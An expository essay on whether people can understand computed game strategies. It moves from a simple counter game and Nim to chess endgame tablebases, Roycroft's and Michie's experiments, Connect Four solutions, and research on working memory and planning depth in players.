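# Can people understand machine-learned strategies? Concepts, lookup tables and the limits of following long sequences of moves

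## What would count as understanding a strategy?

Computer programs play some games perfectly and others better than any person can. In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a move for every situation that can arise. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve by working through data, call this a policy. A program can store a winning strategy in a form from which even an expert can't tell why its moves work. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, worried about this in the 1970s and chose to study it in chess. Understanding such a strategy can mean several things, as a very small game shows.

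### One game in three forms

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ferguson's *Game Theory* and Gupta's *Notes on Combinatorial Games* (2012) both open with this game, which can be solved with very few mathematical tools.

Ferguson works from the end backwards. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all. With four left she loses against good play, because any move leaves one, two or three for her opponent. With five, six or seven she can leave four and pass the losing position across the table. With eight, every move leaves five, six or seven, so eight is lost as well. Carrying on in this way up to 21 gives each number a verdict and, where a win exists, a move. The results make a lookup table, which is a strategy stored as a complete list of positions, each with its best move or its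 value:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Take | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Counters left | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Take | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Counters left | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Take | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 |

A dash marks a position where every move loses against correct replies. (Strictly, a strategy needs a move there too. Taking one counter and hoping will do.)

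A second program could store none of this and work out its moves during play. It would search the game tree, which contains all the sequences of moves that can follow from a position. A ply is one move by one side, and a game from 21 counters lasts from seven plies, if both players always take three, to 21. From four counters, there are only seven complete games: 1-1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1, 2-1-1, 2-2, 1-3 and 3-1. Minimax search works through the tree on the assumption that each side picks its best move. With four counters, the opponent can answer any first move by taking all the remaining counters and winning (1-3, 2-2 or 3-1), so the search scores the position as a loss for the player to move.

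A game that starts with 21 counters can be played out in 223,317 ways. OEIS's *Tribonacci numbers*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives this figure as the number of ordered ways to write 21 as a sum of ones, twos and threes. Each number in the sequence is the sum of the three before it, because the first move leaves one of three smaller games. In the long run, each extra counter multiplies the number of games by about 1.84. A well-written program would avoid most of the work of playing out every game by remembering positions it had already scored, but a person trying to play them all out mentally would get lost long before the end.

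The third form is a rule: leave a multiple of four. A first player who follows it takes one counter from the 21, then answers one counter with three, two with two, and three with one. Each pair of plies after the first move therefore removes four counters, and the pile after the first player's moves runs 20, 16, 12, 8, 4, 0. The opponent can never leave a multiple of four, because removing one, two or three counters from a multiple of four does not produce another. The opponent has three choices at each of five turns, so 3⁵ = 243 of the 223,317 games remain possible, all of them 11 plies long.

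The player to move can win from 16 of the positions with 1 to 21 counters. Each of the 16 has exactly one winning move, and the table, the search and the rule all choose it, so an opponent could not tell from those moves which method was being used. But a twenty-second counter would add one entry to the table and expand the search tree to 410,744 games, while the rule would stay the same.

"Multiple of four" is a concept in the sense used here, a property that many positions share and that a person can recognise and name. "Get the pile down to 16" is a goal, a state to bring about on the way to the win. Neither is written in the table, though a reader may work out the concept from it. If the table had four columns of numbers instead of seven, all the dashes would be in one column and most people would see the pattern at once.

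### Carrying out, predicting, explaining

A person may be able to carry out a machine's strategy by hand, predict the machine's next move, or say what a move is for. Even in a game with 21 counters, someone can have some of these abilities without the others, though people often treat them as one.

A child who can count and read can follow the strategy using the table printed on a card, and nobody will beat her if she moves first. But if someone asks her why she took two from 14, she can only point at the card.

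Someone can also predict a strategy's moves without being able to use the strategy herself. Suppose an onlooker watches a machine that always moves first and follows the rule. After a few games she notices that it answers one with three, two with two and three with one. From then on she predicts every reply correctly. But if she took the machine's place with 21 counters on the table, the pattern wouldn't tell her how to open, because there would be no move to answer. It would also fail if she took over from a bad player who had left 18 counters and the opponent then took one. Following the pattern, she would take three of the remaining 17, but the winning move is to take one.

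A person may also know what moves are for and still be unable to play. Many people who try the game soon see that it is good to leave four, because whatever the other player takes, they can take the rest. They can explain a move from seven to four but have no idea what to do at 15. Minimax search is the extreme case. Anyone can grasp its principle in a minute, and the principle correctly explains in general terms why each move it selects is right, but no one can carry out the search to any great depth. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino apply Michie's terms for this distinction to chess: the search is human-intelligible but not human-executable, while the lookup table is executable but not intelligible. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of forms that are both intelligible and executable.

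Nim, an older relative of the counter game, suggests that a short rule does not always give a person all three abilities. Players face several piles and may take as many counters as they like from any one of them, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The complete solution, which Ferguson credits to C. L. Bouton in 1902, is to write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and move so that every column contains an even number of ones. Piles of 13, 12 and 8 are 1101, 1100 and 1000 in binary. The first and last columns hold an odd number of ones, and taking nine from the pile of 13 leaves 0100, which makes both even. Anyone who can write binary can follow this rule and check whether a machine's move fits it, without knowing why it wins. Ferguson calls the solution "somewhat fanciful" and supplies a proof, which follows the same steps as the argument about multiples of four. If a position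 is balanced when every column is even, then every move from a balanced position breaks the balance, some move from any unbalanced position restores it, and the finished game is balanced.

Changing the game is one way to test whether someone has the link. If the player who takes the last counter loses, the positions to leave become 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. The first player, who used to win, now loses, because 21 belongs to the same series. If taking the last counter still wins but players may remove one, three or four counters, Ferguson shows that the positions to leave are those with a remainder of zero or two on division by seven. A person who knows why four mattered in the original game can work out the first change in a few minutes and has a fair chance at the second, while the child with the card needs a new card for each.

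### Why chess endgames

The counter game is too easy to test human understanding for long. Chess endgames are harder, and a computer can still solve many of them completely. An endgame is the late stage of a game, when few pieces remain, such as a king and queen against a king and rook. The queen is the most powerful piece, and the rook is the next. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can answer. With so few pieces, a computer can list every position and work backwards from the checkmates, much as Ferguson works backwards from the empty table. The result is an endgame tablebase, a lookup table for every position with those pieces.

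Chess has two complications that the counter game lacks. It allows draws, and a piece that has moved can usually move back, so a player who knew only which positions were won might move among them forever without winning. Tables therefore commonly record how many moves the win takes, and optimal play means winning in the fewest moves or, for the loser, delaying the loss as long as possible. Van Emden and Vellino report that an early table for king and pawn against king had 98,304 entries, and one for king and queen against king and rook had about four million. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, chess masters "flounder" in some endgames of only a few million positions. Human play therefore falls measurably short of the complete answers in the tables.

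### Programs and weights

A programmed strategy consists of instructions that somebody wrote. For the counter game, they might be "divide the number of counters by four and take the remainder", which a reader can check line by line. But being able to read a program does not always help a person understand its strategy. The program that plays from a table has one instruction, "find this position and make the move beside it", and the strategy is in the entries, which are too numerous for a person to take in. The program that plays by minimax search is short too. Van Emden and Vellino point out that for chess it needs only the rules and the principle that one side's gain is the other side's loss, and that a person can easily check it for correctness. However, it does too much calculation for a person to follow.

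A neural network stores its strategy in weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The network receives a position as a row of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums. It repeats this over several layers until it has a score for each possible move. Nobody writes the strategy down as a rule, and individual weights need not correspond to anything a player would recognise.

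How opaque a learned strategy is depends partly on how the position is encoded. If a network that has learned the counter game receives the number of counters in binary, it can play perfectly using only the last two digits, because multiples of four are exactly the numbers that end in 00. Someone inspecting the weights might well notice that the other digits hardly affect the output. If the network instead has 21 separate inputs, one for each possible number, it can play just as well with weights that amount to a lookup table and need not connect 8 with 12. The inspector could feed in all 21 numbers and write down the answers, but she would only recover the table and would still have to find the concept. Chess has too many positions even for that, about 10⁵⁰ by an estimate that van Emden and Vellino cite.

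*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) recounts Michie's comparison between a chess program that could not explain its endgame strategy and learning programs that cannot explain their decisions. He did not think the two kinds of opacity were very different. Human experts also have trouble explaining what they do. Michie separated know-how from "say-how", the part of a skill that its owner can put into words, and reported that in his laboratory's tests the share experts could articulate fell quickly as the skill grew more complex. So it would be odd to demand that a machine's strategy be clearer in every detail than a grandmaster's.

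### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for learning programs. A program meets the weak criterion if its performance improves with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

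A network that wins the counter game more often the longer it trains meets only the weak criterion. A program that prints the rule "leave a multiple of four" meets the strong one. Read literally, the strong criterion also covers a program that prints the lookup table, which is a fair reason to want a stricter criterion.

A case from plant pathology illustrates the strong criterion. Michie describes a program that derived rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 307 known cases. On 376 new cases, its rules were more than 99 per cent accurate. Rules drawn from Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in these diseases, were 83 per cent accurate, and 93 per cent after he worked to improve them. Jacobsen then adopted the machine's rules as his reference. This is good evidence that he could read them, but the ultra-strong criterion requires measuring how well people diagnose after learning the rules.

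Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, state the measurement as a difference:

E = τₑₓ − τₕ

Researchers divide people at random into two groups. One studies examples of the task unaided, and the other studies the machine's explanation. Both then answer new questions without the material in front of them. The unaided group's average score is τₕ, the taught group's is τₑₓ, and E is the difference, τₑₓ − τₕ. A machine can count as ultra-strong only if E is above zero by more than chance would explain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that this criterion lets experiments test whether an explanation helps people, and trials so far have produced both successes and failures.

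For the counter game, the new questions might start from 37 counters, where a memorised table that stops at 21 has no entry but the rule gives the answer (take one). E is measured relative to the unaided group, so if most of that group discover the rule for themselves, E will be near zero however clear the machine's explanation was. A good score is also mainly evidence that people can carry out the strategy, since those who learned "leave a multiple of four" by rote would raise τₑₓ as much as those who knew why it works. Testing people on a task related to the one they studied comes closer to separating these two groups. Ai and colleagues taught people to find faults in electrical circuits, then also tested them on blocked water pipes and on searching an ordered list. A similar test for the counter game would be to change the rules after the lesson so that whoever takes the last counter loses.

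## Why does a complete table of best moves explain so little?

### Toronto, 1977

At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to win with king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few special positions, and masters can ordinarily do so against any human opponent. Berliner and Day played against a program by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, which looked up its moves in a table of about four million entries that stored the best play for both sides in every position of this ending. According to Michie's account, which van Emden and Vellino quote, the two masters tried many times and could not win.

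They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, and his program could only produce more moves. Michie concluded that the program had "no conceptual interface". It contained no ideas, themes or goals, so it could not produce a remark such as "White must now drive the king to the edge".

Michie was arguing that people should write programs with such an interface, and the episode was a demonstration rather than a controlled trial. But a recollection in ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes a similar result at a later tournament in New Jersey, where top players said that winning with the queen was quite easy, then repeatedly failed to do it against Thompson's table. Their methods presumably worked against people because people defend in ways that look sensible to other people. The moves in a table need not look sensible, and Van Emden and Vellino remark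 that an optimal move may even seem wrong to a master.

### Building a table backwards

Thompson could not explain the defence because he had written only a procedure that derives it from the rules of chess.

First the program lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black. Four pieces on 64 squares can stand in 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways, but most of these are reflections or rotations of one another. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes how to leave out the duplicates by keeping the white king inside a triangle of ten squares, which leaves 462 distinct placings of the two kings. The other two pieces can each stand on any of 64 squares, so there are 462 × 64 × 64 = 1,892,352 positions. Counting each position once for each side to move gives about 3.8 million, which is close to the figure Michie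 gave for Thompson's table.

Next the program finds every checkmate position, labels it zero, and works backward one ply at a time. For example, in a smaller ending with a white king and queen against a lone black king, Black is in checkmate when the white king is on b6, the white queen is on b7 and the black king is on a8. (Players name squares by column, a to h, and row, 1 to 8.) The queen could have come to b7 from h7, so the program labels the position with the queen on h7 and White to move "win in one ply". It does the same for every other square the queen could have come from.

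In the next position, the black king is on b8, White's king and queen are still on b6 and h7, and it is Black's turn. The black king can move only to a8, after which White mates on b7, or to c8, after which White mates on c7. The program has already labelled both resulting positions as wins for White, so it labels this one "loss in two plies".

A single good move makes a position a win, but a position is a loss only if every legal move fails. If d(p) is the number of plies to mate from a position p that White wins, and q stands for the positions one move away, then:

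White to move: d(p) = 1 + the smallest d(q)

Black to move: d(p) = 1 + the largest d(q)

The program repeats the two steps until a pass through the list adds no new label. Any position still without one is a draw.

Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first. Pawns complicate the order because a pawn that reaches the last row turns into another piece. Lichess' *Op1*, from the charity behind a free chess site, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, where a correct table requires the tables for 175 other eight-piece endings.

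The program that builds the table only has to generate legal moves and compare numbers. It doesn't refer to properties like "the king is near the edge". A person also cannot check the table by reading it. Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote that the only known way to validate such a table was to build another from scratch and compare the two.

### How far the tables reach

Complete tables now exist for every ending with up to seven pieces, kings included. Lichess puts the number of seven-piece positions at about 4.2 × 10¹⁴. The first full set that the public could consult came out in 2012 and took up about 140 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). A later format, Syzygy, needs about 18 terabytes.

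With eight pieces, the number of positions rises to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. Lichess offers about 69 terabytes of tables for the positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote without a capture. These positions make up 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice.

Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy format, described a program for building the remaining eight-piece tables in a 2026 forum thread, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, where he posts as syzygy. He estimated that the full set would have 2,520 tables and take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes. After building two of the easier tables, he thought storing the set would be a bigger problem than computing it. People still validate a table by building a second one independently. For one of de Man's two tables, four knights against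 two rooks, his counts of wins, draws and losses matched those of Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who had computed the same ending.

The longest win takes a little over 30 moves with four pieces, 115 with five and 262 with six. For seven pieces, Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* gives 517 moves by each side (1,034 plies) before a capture or promotion changes the ending. A seven-piece win of 549 moves to checkmate is also on record, but Bourzutschky, whom ChessBase quotes, thinks that number is misleading because a pawn promotes to a knight after six moves and the real difficulty only begins there. Bourzutschky has computed all the eight-piece endings without pawns, and the longest win he found takes 584 moves. Some people had expected eight-piece wins of more than 1,000 moves.

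Record positions tend to be very unusual. In the 584-move win, one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour, which can happen only if a pawn has been promoted to a bishop. De Man's longest white win with four knights starts from a position that no legal game can reach, because two knights are giving check at once. A teacher would leave such positions out, but they take up as much room in a table as positions that players meet every week.

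### A specialist with every answer available

Berliner and Day played against the table's defence with no chance to study it first. John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, spent much longer on the problem. He was a lifelong student of endgames and a strong player, though not a master. He had already shown that a person can learn some endings perfectly. In 1980 Kopec and Niblett used a table to test him on rook against knight, and he played every move correctly.

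For his next attempt, Roycroft wanted an ending too complex for an unaided specialist to master, and he chose two bishops against a knight. Players had long thought it was a draw. In 1851 Kling and Horwitz had described a defensive formation for it, with the knight next to a corner square and the king beside it. At Roycroft's suggestion, Thompson computed the ending, and in 1983 they announced that the bishops win from all but a few elementary or bizarre positions. The table covers about 250 million positions, and the longest wins take 66 moves.

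Roycroft's paper on the experiment, *Expert Against Oracle*, accompanies Michie and Hayes-Michie's report. In the first part of the experiment, which began in October 1984, he could use any help except the table. The only exception was twelve lines of play that he already had from it. He then played the ending against the table.

In the second part, Roycroft could consult the table as much as he liked. For any position, it gave every optimal move and how long the win would still take. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe the result as at least partial mastery, though he had not mastered the ending as a whole. That is a real achievement in an ending that nobody had known how to win, but a modest one for a man who had played rook against knight without a mistake and could now look up the best moves in any position.

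Roycroft's 1983 description of one of the longest wins, which he divided into five phases, shows some of the difficulty. First, White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves. Black then retreats in good order to the Kling and Horwitz formation, in about 14 moves. White needs about eight more to reach one of only four known positions that drive the black king out of the formation for good. The fourth phase is the longest, at more than 20 moves, and Roycroft called it complex and fluid, and marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". It ends with the black king on the edge, near a corner, with the knight beside it, but he could hardly explain how this comes about. In the fifth phase, White wins the knight in a dozen or so moves. Every phase except the fourth has a goal that a player could aim for.

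### Seventy-one moves and three readers

Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted to know whether there are "ultra-complex domains", problems so complex that no effective human concepts for them exist, or that experts could never construct any. They thought routing and the control of industrial processes with many variables might be examples outside chess. In chess, the endgame of two bishops against a knight had been a candidate until Roycroft partly mastered it. They then turned to queen against two bishops, which has about 100 million positions after allowing for symmetry and which they expected to be harder.

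Roycroft wrote to thirteen chess masters, analysts and endgame specialists. (The report calls them all grandmasters, but only four have that title in its own list.) He enclosed a longest win for the queen, 71 moves with best play by both sides, and asked them to describe its main features in their own words, as phases if they saw any. He included his five phases for the other ending as a guide. Three replied, and all wanted to stay anonymous.

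One found the play very hard to understand and saw recurring features but no phases. Another divided the win at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third saw three phases, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, divided at moves 10 and 43, so the two who found phases agreed on no boundary. The three also disagreed about the white king. The first thought it was not very active, and the third thought it mostly kept watch while the queen did the work. The second thought the queen could not win without the king's help, and defined one phase by the king's march to the centre.

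All three readers did agree that White must keep Black out of a certain defensive formation, in which the king and bishops stand close together near a corner and the queen cannot break them up. Chess writers had known of this formation since the 1760s and named it after one of them, Lolli. So the readers shared the concept of a position to avoid, but they could not agree on how the moves were organised.

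The second reader thought the material itself might be the reason for this. Each short manoeuvre in the line was familiar: pinning a bishop, attacking from two sides, making Black move when any move does harm. But the reader found no pattern that a player could use to work out which manoeuvre came next, and suspected there was none. The whole win could be seen as a single manoeuvre about 70 moves long. Human players can hardly see a tenth that far ahead, so teachers invent phases for the win, but the reader questioned whether those phases really exist.

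Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the ten missing replies to awe at the complexity of the problem. That may be right, but the letter asked busy people to annotate 71 moves of an ending that hardly ever occurs, and some of them may just have had other priorities. Three readings of one line are also far too few to show that an ending has no concepts. They are better evidence that a phase in an annotated win can be the annotator's invention, since the two readers who found phases divided the same moves quite differently, and one of them admitted that teachers invent phases.

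One of the thirteen had more success with tables. John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, used Thompson's tables to write *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* (1994). He took the verdicts and lines of play from the tables but wrote the explanations himself. The book suggests that a patient expert can get instruction out of a table, though it does not show how much better its readers play. In hard cases like Roycroft's ending, an expert has the correct moves but still cannot organise them.

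### What the entries lack

The most obvious objection to a table is its size. Van Emden and Vellino imagine one as a telephone directory. At 400 entries to a page, Thompson's table would fill 10,000 pages. If size were the only problem, compressing the table should help, and we can test this with Connect Four.

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 4.53 × 10¹² positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). Researchers had thought a complete table infeasible until Böck built one in 47 hours on a single processor core (*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, 2025). The table fills 89.6 gigabytes, or less than a fifth of a bit per position.

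Böck's program saves space by handling positions in sets. It works forwards from the empty grid, collecting every position that can arise after each number of discs up to 42. Then it works backwards and sorts each set into wins, draws and losses, by the same reasoning as in chess. It stores a set as a binary decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions about single cells of the grid, in which different positions share as many questions as possible. To look up a position, the program answers questions in turn until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set".

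This table is complete and highly compressed, and it consists of questions. But the part for positions with 27 discs alone has more than 1.1 billion questions, and none is about a threat, a trap or anything else a player would name. The number of questions also depends on how the program encodes the grid. Böck needed about 95 million to describe the set of all positions with one encoding and about 60 million with another. He chose the encoding that saved memory, and there was no reason for it to match what players see.

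People solved Connect Four 37 years before the table existed. Böck mentions that Allen did it in 1988 by describing winning strategies, and that Allis published a solution based on rules of play 15 days later. Both solved the game only from its opening position, which is a smaller job than covering every position. Still, they found these strategies without the table, so the lack of a short description in the table does not mean that the game has none.

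Chess tables compress well too, because similar positions often have the same outcome, according to a forum reply on Lichess. But the size of a file is a poor guide to how much there is to explain, and what compresses well may not be what a player wants to know. De Man built a table for the unlikely ending of six knights against a bare king. The file of outcomes takes up 46 megabytes, and the file of distances to a checkmate or a capture, which a program needs to make progress, is 37 times as large. A person can summarize the outcomes as "the knights nearly always win" and still not know how to win. With four knights against two rooks, the outcomes take up four times as much space as the distances, because most positions are draws and have no distance to store.

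A table also doesn't show what a move is for. If a move leads from a position 23 moves from the win to one 22 moves from the win, the only reason for it in the table is that 22 is less than 23. The same kind of reason applies to every good move in every ending. In the 71-move win, the queen several times leaves the black pieces for a distant part of the board. The first of Roycroft's readers had to supply the purpose, explaining that the queen goes there to control important squares.

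Lichess gives a famous example from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Black could have drawn only by moving a bishop into the corner, and analysts took about thirty years to prove this. Anyone can now look the position up in a table and see that every other move loses, but they still have to work out for themselves what the bishop does in the corner.

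For short stretches of play, annotators add the missing purposes to a table's moves, and researchers have drawn whole lists of goals from tables in this way. This gets difficult in Roycroft's fourth phase, even though he had every move of it in front of him.

A table's best moves look strange partly because they minimise a count chosen by whoever builds the table. Lichess describes three common counts: moves to checkmate; moves to a checkmate, capture or promotion; and moves to a checkmate, capture or pawn move. All three kinds of table give the same winner, apart from complications with the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But they can recommend different moves. The second count is fairly natural for players, who like to simplify into an ending they know how to win. A program using the third pushes pawns as early as possible, which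 often looks odd.

A player who can choose between a messy win in 10 moves and a simple one in 14 will rightly take the simple one. A program using a table that counts moves to mate will always choose the 10-move win. This is a good reason not to treat the optimal line as the thing to explain. As Roycroft's second reader observed, a player does not need the shortest solution, only an organised procedure that works. But a table with a better measure than moves to mate would still not show the purpose of a move. Böck's table records only wins, draws and losses, so it does not distinguish between winning moves, and he had to add a search to find the fastest.

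The last difficulty is that similar-looking positions can need quite different treatment. Roycroft's second reader gave an example from queen against two bishops. White has a king on h5 and a queen on e8, and Black has a king on g7 and bishops on f6 and f5. White wins if Black has to move, but the game is a draw if White has to move. If all five pieces are one column further left, White wins whoever moves first. A player who had learned the position by its general look would misjudge one of these cases.

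Neighbouring positions differ in the counter game too. A pile of 12 is a loss for the player to move, and a pile of 13 is a win. This makes sense to anyone who knows the rule, which groups 12 with 8 and 16 rather than with 13. So a table with sharp differences between neighbours may only need sorting by a better property. For the position with the bishops, players have part of such a property in Lolli's formation, which depends on being near the corner. We don't know whether some undiscovered property would also make sense of the moves in Roycroft's fourth phase. His failure to find one is evidence against it, but he was one man working with the concepts chess players already had.

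### "Why not this move?"

A defender of tables could object that they explain more than this suggests. For any move, a table gives the outcome and, if the move is a mistake, the reply that exploits it, the best answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game. No human teacher can do this without error for every move in every position. People often want this sort of explanation. A student who asks why White played the queen to d2 may only want to know why her own move would have been worse.

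The objection is sound when a mistake is punished quickly. Roycroft's second reader explained two tempting mistakes near the end of the 71-move win in this way. In one, White's queen goes to the wrong square on move 70, Black gives two bishop checks, and if the white king steps away from the checks, Black reaches Lolli's formation, so a student who knows that formation needs no further explanation.

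But most refutations in a long ending take more than a few moves. The first reader, an expert who had the whole winning line on paper, finished by asking how White wins if Black plays the king to c2 on move 33 or move 34. The table can answer each question with a new line of up to 38 moves, but the reader can then ask about Black's other options at every turn of that line. If Black has only three moves worth considering at each of 20 turns, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, lines, and even one line of that length is more than most people can follow in their heads.

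Drawn positions are even harder to explain. If a move turns a win into a draw, the proof is a defence that holds for ever, so there is no final position to point to. The second reader complained that the computer will show how to win, but that learning how to draw means asking it a great many questions in a row.

Knowing the rule makes a refutation short, as the counter game shows. Suppose a player takes one counter from 14 and her opponent takes one more, leaving 12. Anyone who knows the rule can see at once that her move was a mistake, because 12 is a multiple of four. With only the table, they would have to follow the game to the last counter or trust the dash under 12.

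## How long a sequence of moves can a person follow in the head?

Without the rule, a person checking that a pile of 12 is lost has to try all three of the loser's options at each of the loser's three turns. That makes 27 sequences of six moves, even if they find the winner's right reply every time. They also have to remember how many counters are left, whose turn it is and which options they have already tried. This relies on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Psychologists have disagreed about its capacity since the 1950s.

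### Seven items or four?

In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller proposed the best-known figure, seven plus or minus two. He compared two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard or saw a single stimulus, such as a tone, and said which of several categories it belonged to. They could tell apart about six or seven categories. In the other, people repeated a list as soon as it ended, and they could repeat about as many items. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller was cautious about whether the similarity between the two results was more than a coincidence.

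Miller measured memory in chunks, each made up of several items that a practised person remembers as one unit. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, note that chunks can contain other chunks, as a phrase contains words and a word contains letters. So how much a person can remember depends both on the limit of seven chunks and on what she has already learned to treat as one unit.

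In 2001 Nelson Cowan, another American psychologist, put the limit at about four chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives 9 1 7 0 3 1 2 as an example of seven unrelated digits, and 911 007 101 123 as an example of four chunks. The second list is five digits longer, but there is less to learn for anyone who recognises 911 as the American emergency number and 007 as James Bond's number. Cowan's figure comes from experiments that prevented people, as far as possible, from grouping items or using long-term memory. In those conditions people hold three to five items, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*. The two figures therefore partly describe different conditions.

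*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which the limit on recall depended on the conditions. When people had to recall words in exact order, they did about as well with eight single words as with four pairs they had learned beforehand, so the limit seemed to be eight words. When the scoring was more lenient about order, they did about as well with six pairs as with six single words, so the limit seemed to be six chunks. When the experimenters stopped people from silently rehearsing, they recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs. The limit also depends on the material, since people can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. We should not expect any of these numbers to carry over directly to chess positions.

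Graeme Halford and three colleagues asked a different question in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005). They wanted to know how many variables a person can relate to one another at once. They showed people graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the others, as when a medicine works better for the old than for the young, but only among women. Nobody could solve such a problem a piece at a time. People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. Since the graphs were in front of them, forgetting the data does not explain the limit. (Other researchers have since built memory limits into a formal bound on how complex an explanation can be and still help a learner.)

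Halford's limit may matter more for chess than Miller's. One of Roycroft's readers described a queen-against-two-bishops position whose result depended on where five pieces stood and which side was to move. A player who has to relate all of these separately is over the limit, but one who sees the king and bishops as a single formation has fewer things to relate.

### Following a computer program

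In most memory experiments people only have to remember a list, but someone following a line of play has to keep updating what she remembers. People do something similar when they work out in their heads what a computer program will do. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) studied this in people who could read simple code and were told not to use pen and paper.

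The first experiment measured how many values 15 people could remember when they had no other task. Each person saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then gave the value for every name, in a shuffled order. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the names were letters and 7.2 when the names were nouns, a difference that could be due to chance. Five of the 15 averaged nine or more in both versions, so ten pairs may have been too few to find their limit.

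The second experiment added calculation. A person might see "x = 3 + 4" and type 7. That line then disappeared and another took its place, such as "t = x − 1". This continued for up to 11 lines, and the attempt ended at the first wrong answer. Fourteen people made ten attempts each and reached line eight on average. Crichton and colleagues estimated from this that people were holding about six values in memory. That is slightly fewer than in the first experiment, but again the difference could be chance, so there is no clear sign that easy sums used up memory.

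Of the 101 errors, 53 were answers that a person would get by mixing up the values of two variables. A similar mistake in chess would be to remember that a knight and a bishop have both moved but confuse their positions. The other 48 looked like arithmetic mistakes. The arithmetic mistakes typically came around line three or four, and the swaps around line seven. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers sorted the errors, because with more variables, more wrong answers could result from a swap.

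### How far ahead players look

Someone tracing a program has one correct next line to follow, but a player also has to choose which moves to think about. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, so nobody can plan a whole game from the start, but it is simple enough to model.

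The researchers' model of a player scores a position quickly by counting small patterns of pieces. It then looks further along the most promising lines, drops the weak ones, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves. For 40 people playing one another, it predicted about 41 per cent of the moves held back for testing, far above chance. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search tree, counting both players' moves.

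In one experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A 200-point advantage on that scale gives about a 76 per cent chance of winning. The players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply (one move by one player) per session. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of the 90 points and fewer oversights for 46. Planning also deepened with practice among 1,000 users of a phone app who had each played at least 100 games.

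People's estimated planning depth under the model was four to six plies, more than the players themselves reported and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely. It also often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and the estimates fell when they added a rule for stopping sooner. Planning depth increased with practice under several versions of the rule, so the increase is more trustworthy than the depth itself. When 30 people had 20 seconds per move instead of five, they planned slightly deeper but played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more.

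People new to a game probably look less far ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* concludes that newcomers rely on quick, shallow simulation. It compares a model of such newcomers with an expert model, based on van Opheusden's, that searches about five plies deep.

*Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes chess players recorded between 1938 and 1943 as they thought aloud about an unfamiliar position from a real game. The grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players and found them sooner, but they did not clearly look further ahead. They seldom considered more than 100 continuations before moving.

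In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment with one of de Groot's positions and 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels. The two lower levels were class A (rated 1800 to 2000) and class B (rated 1600 to 1800). Players had up to 30 minutes and could not move the pieces.

| Level | Average depth of a line, in plies | Positions considered | First moves considered |
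|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 5.0 | 58.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 4.6 | 58.3 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 3.7 | 56.8 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 2.9 | 33.9 | 4.8 |

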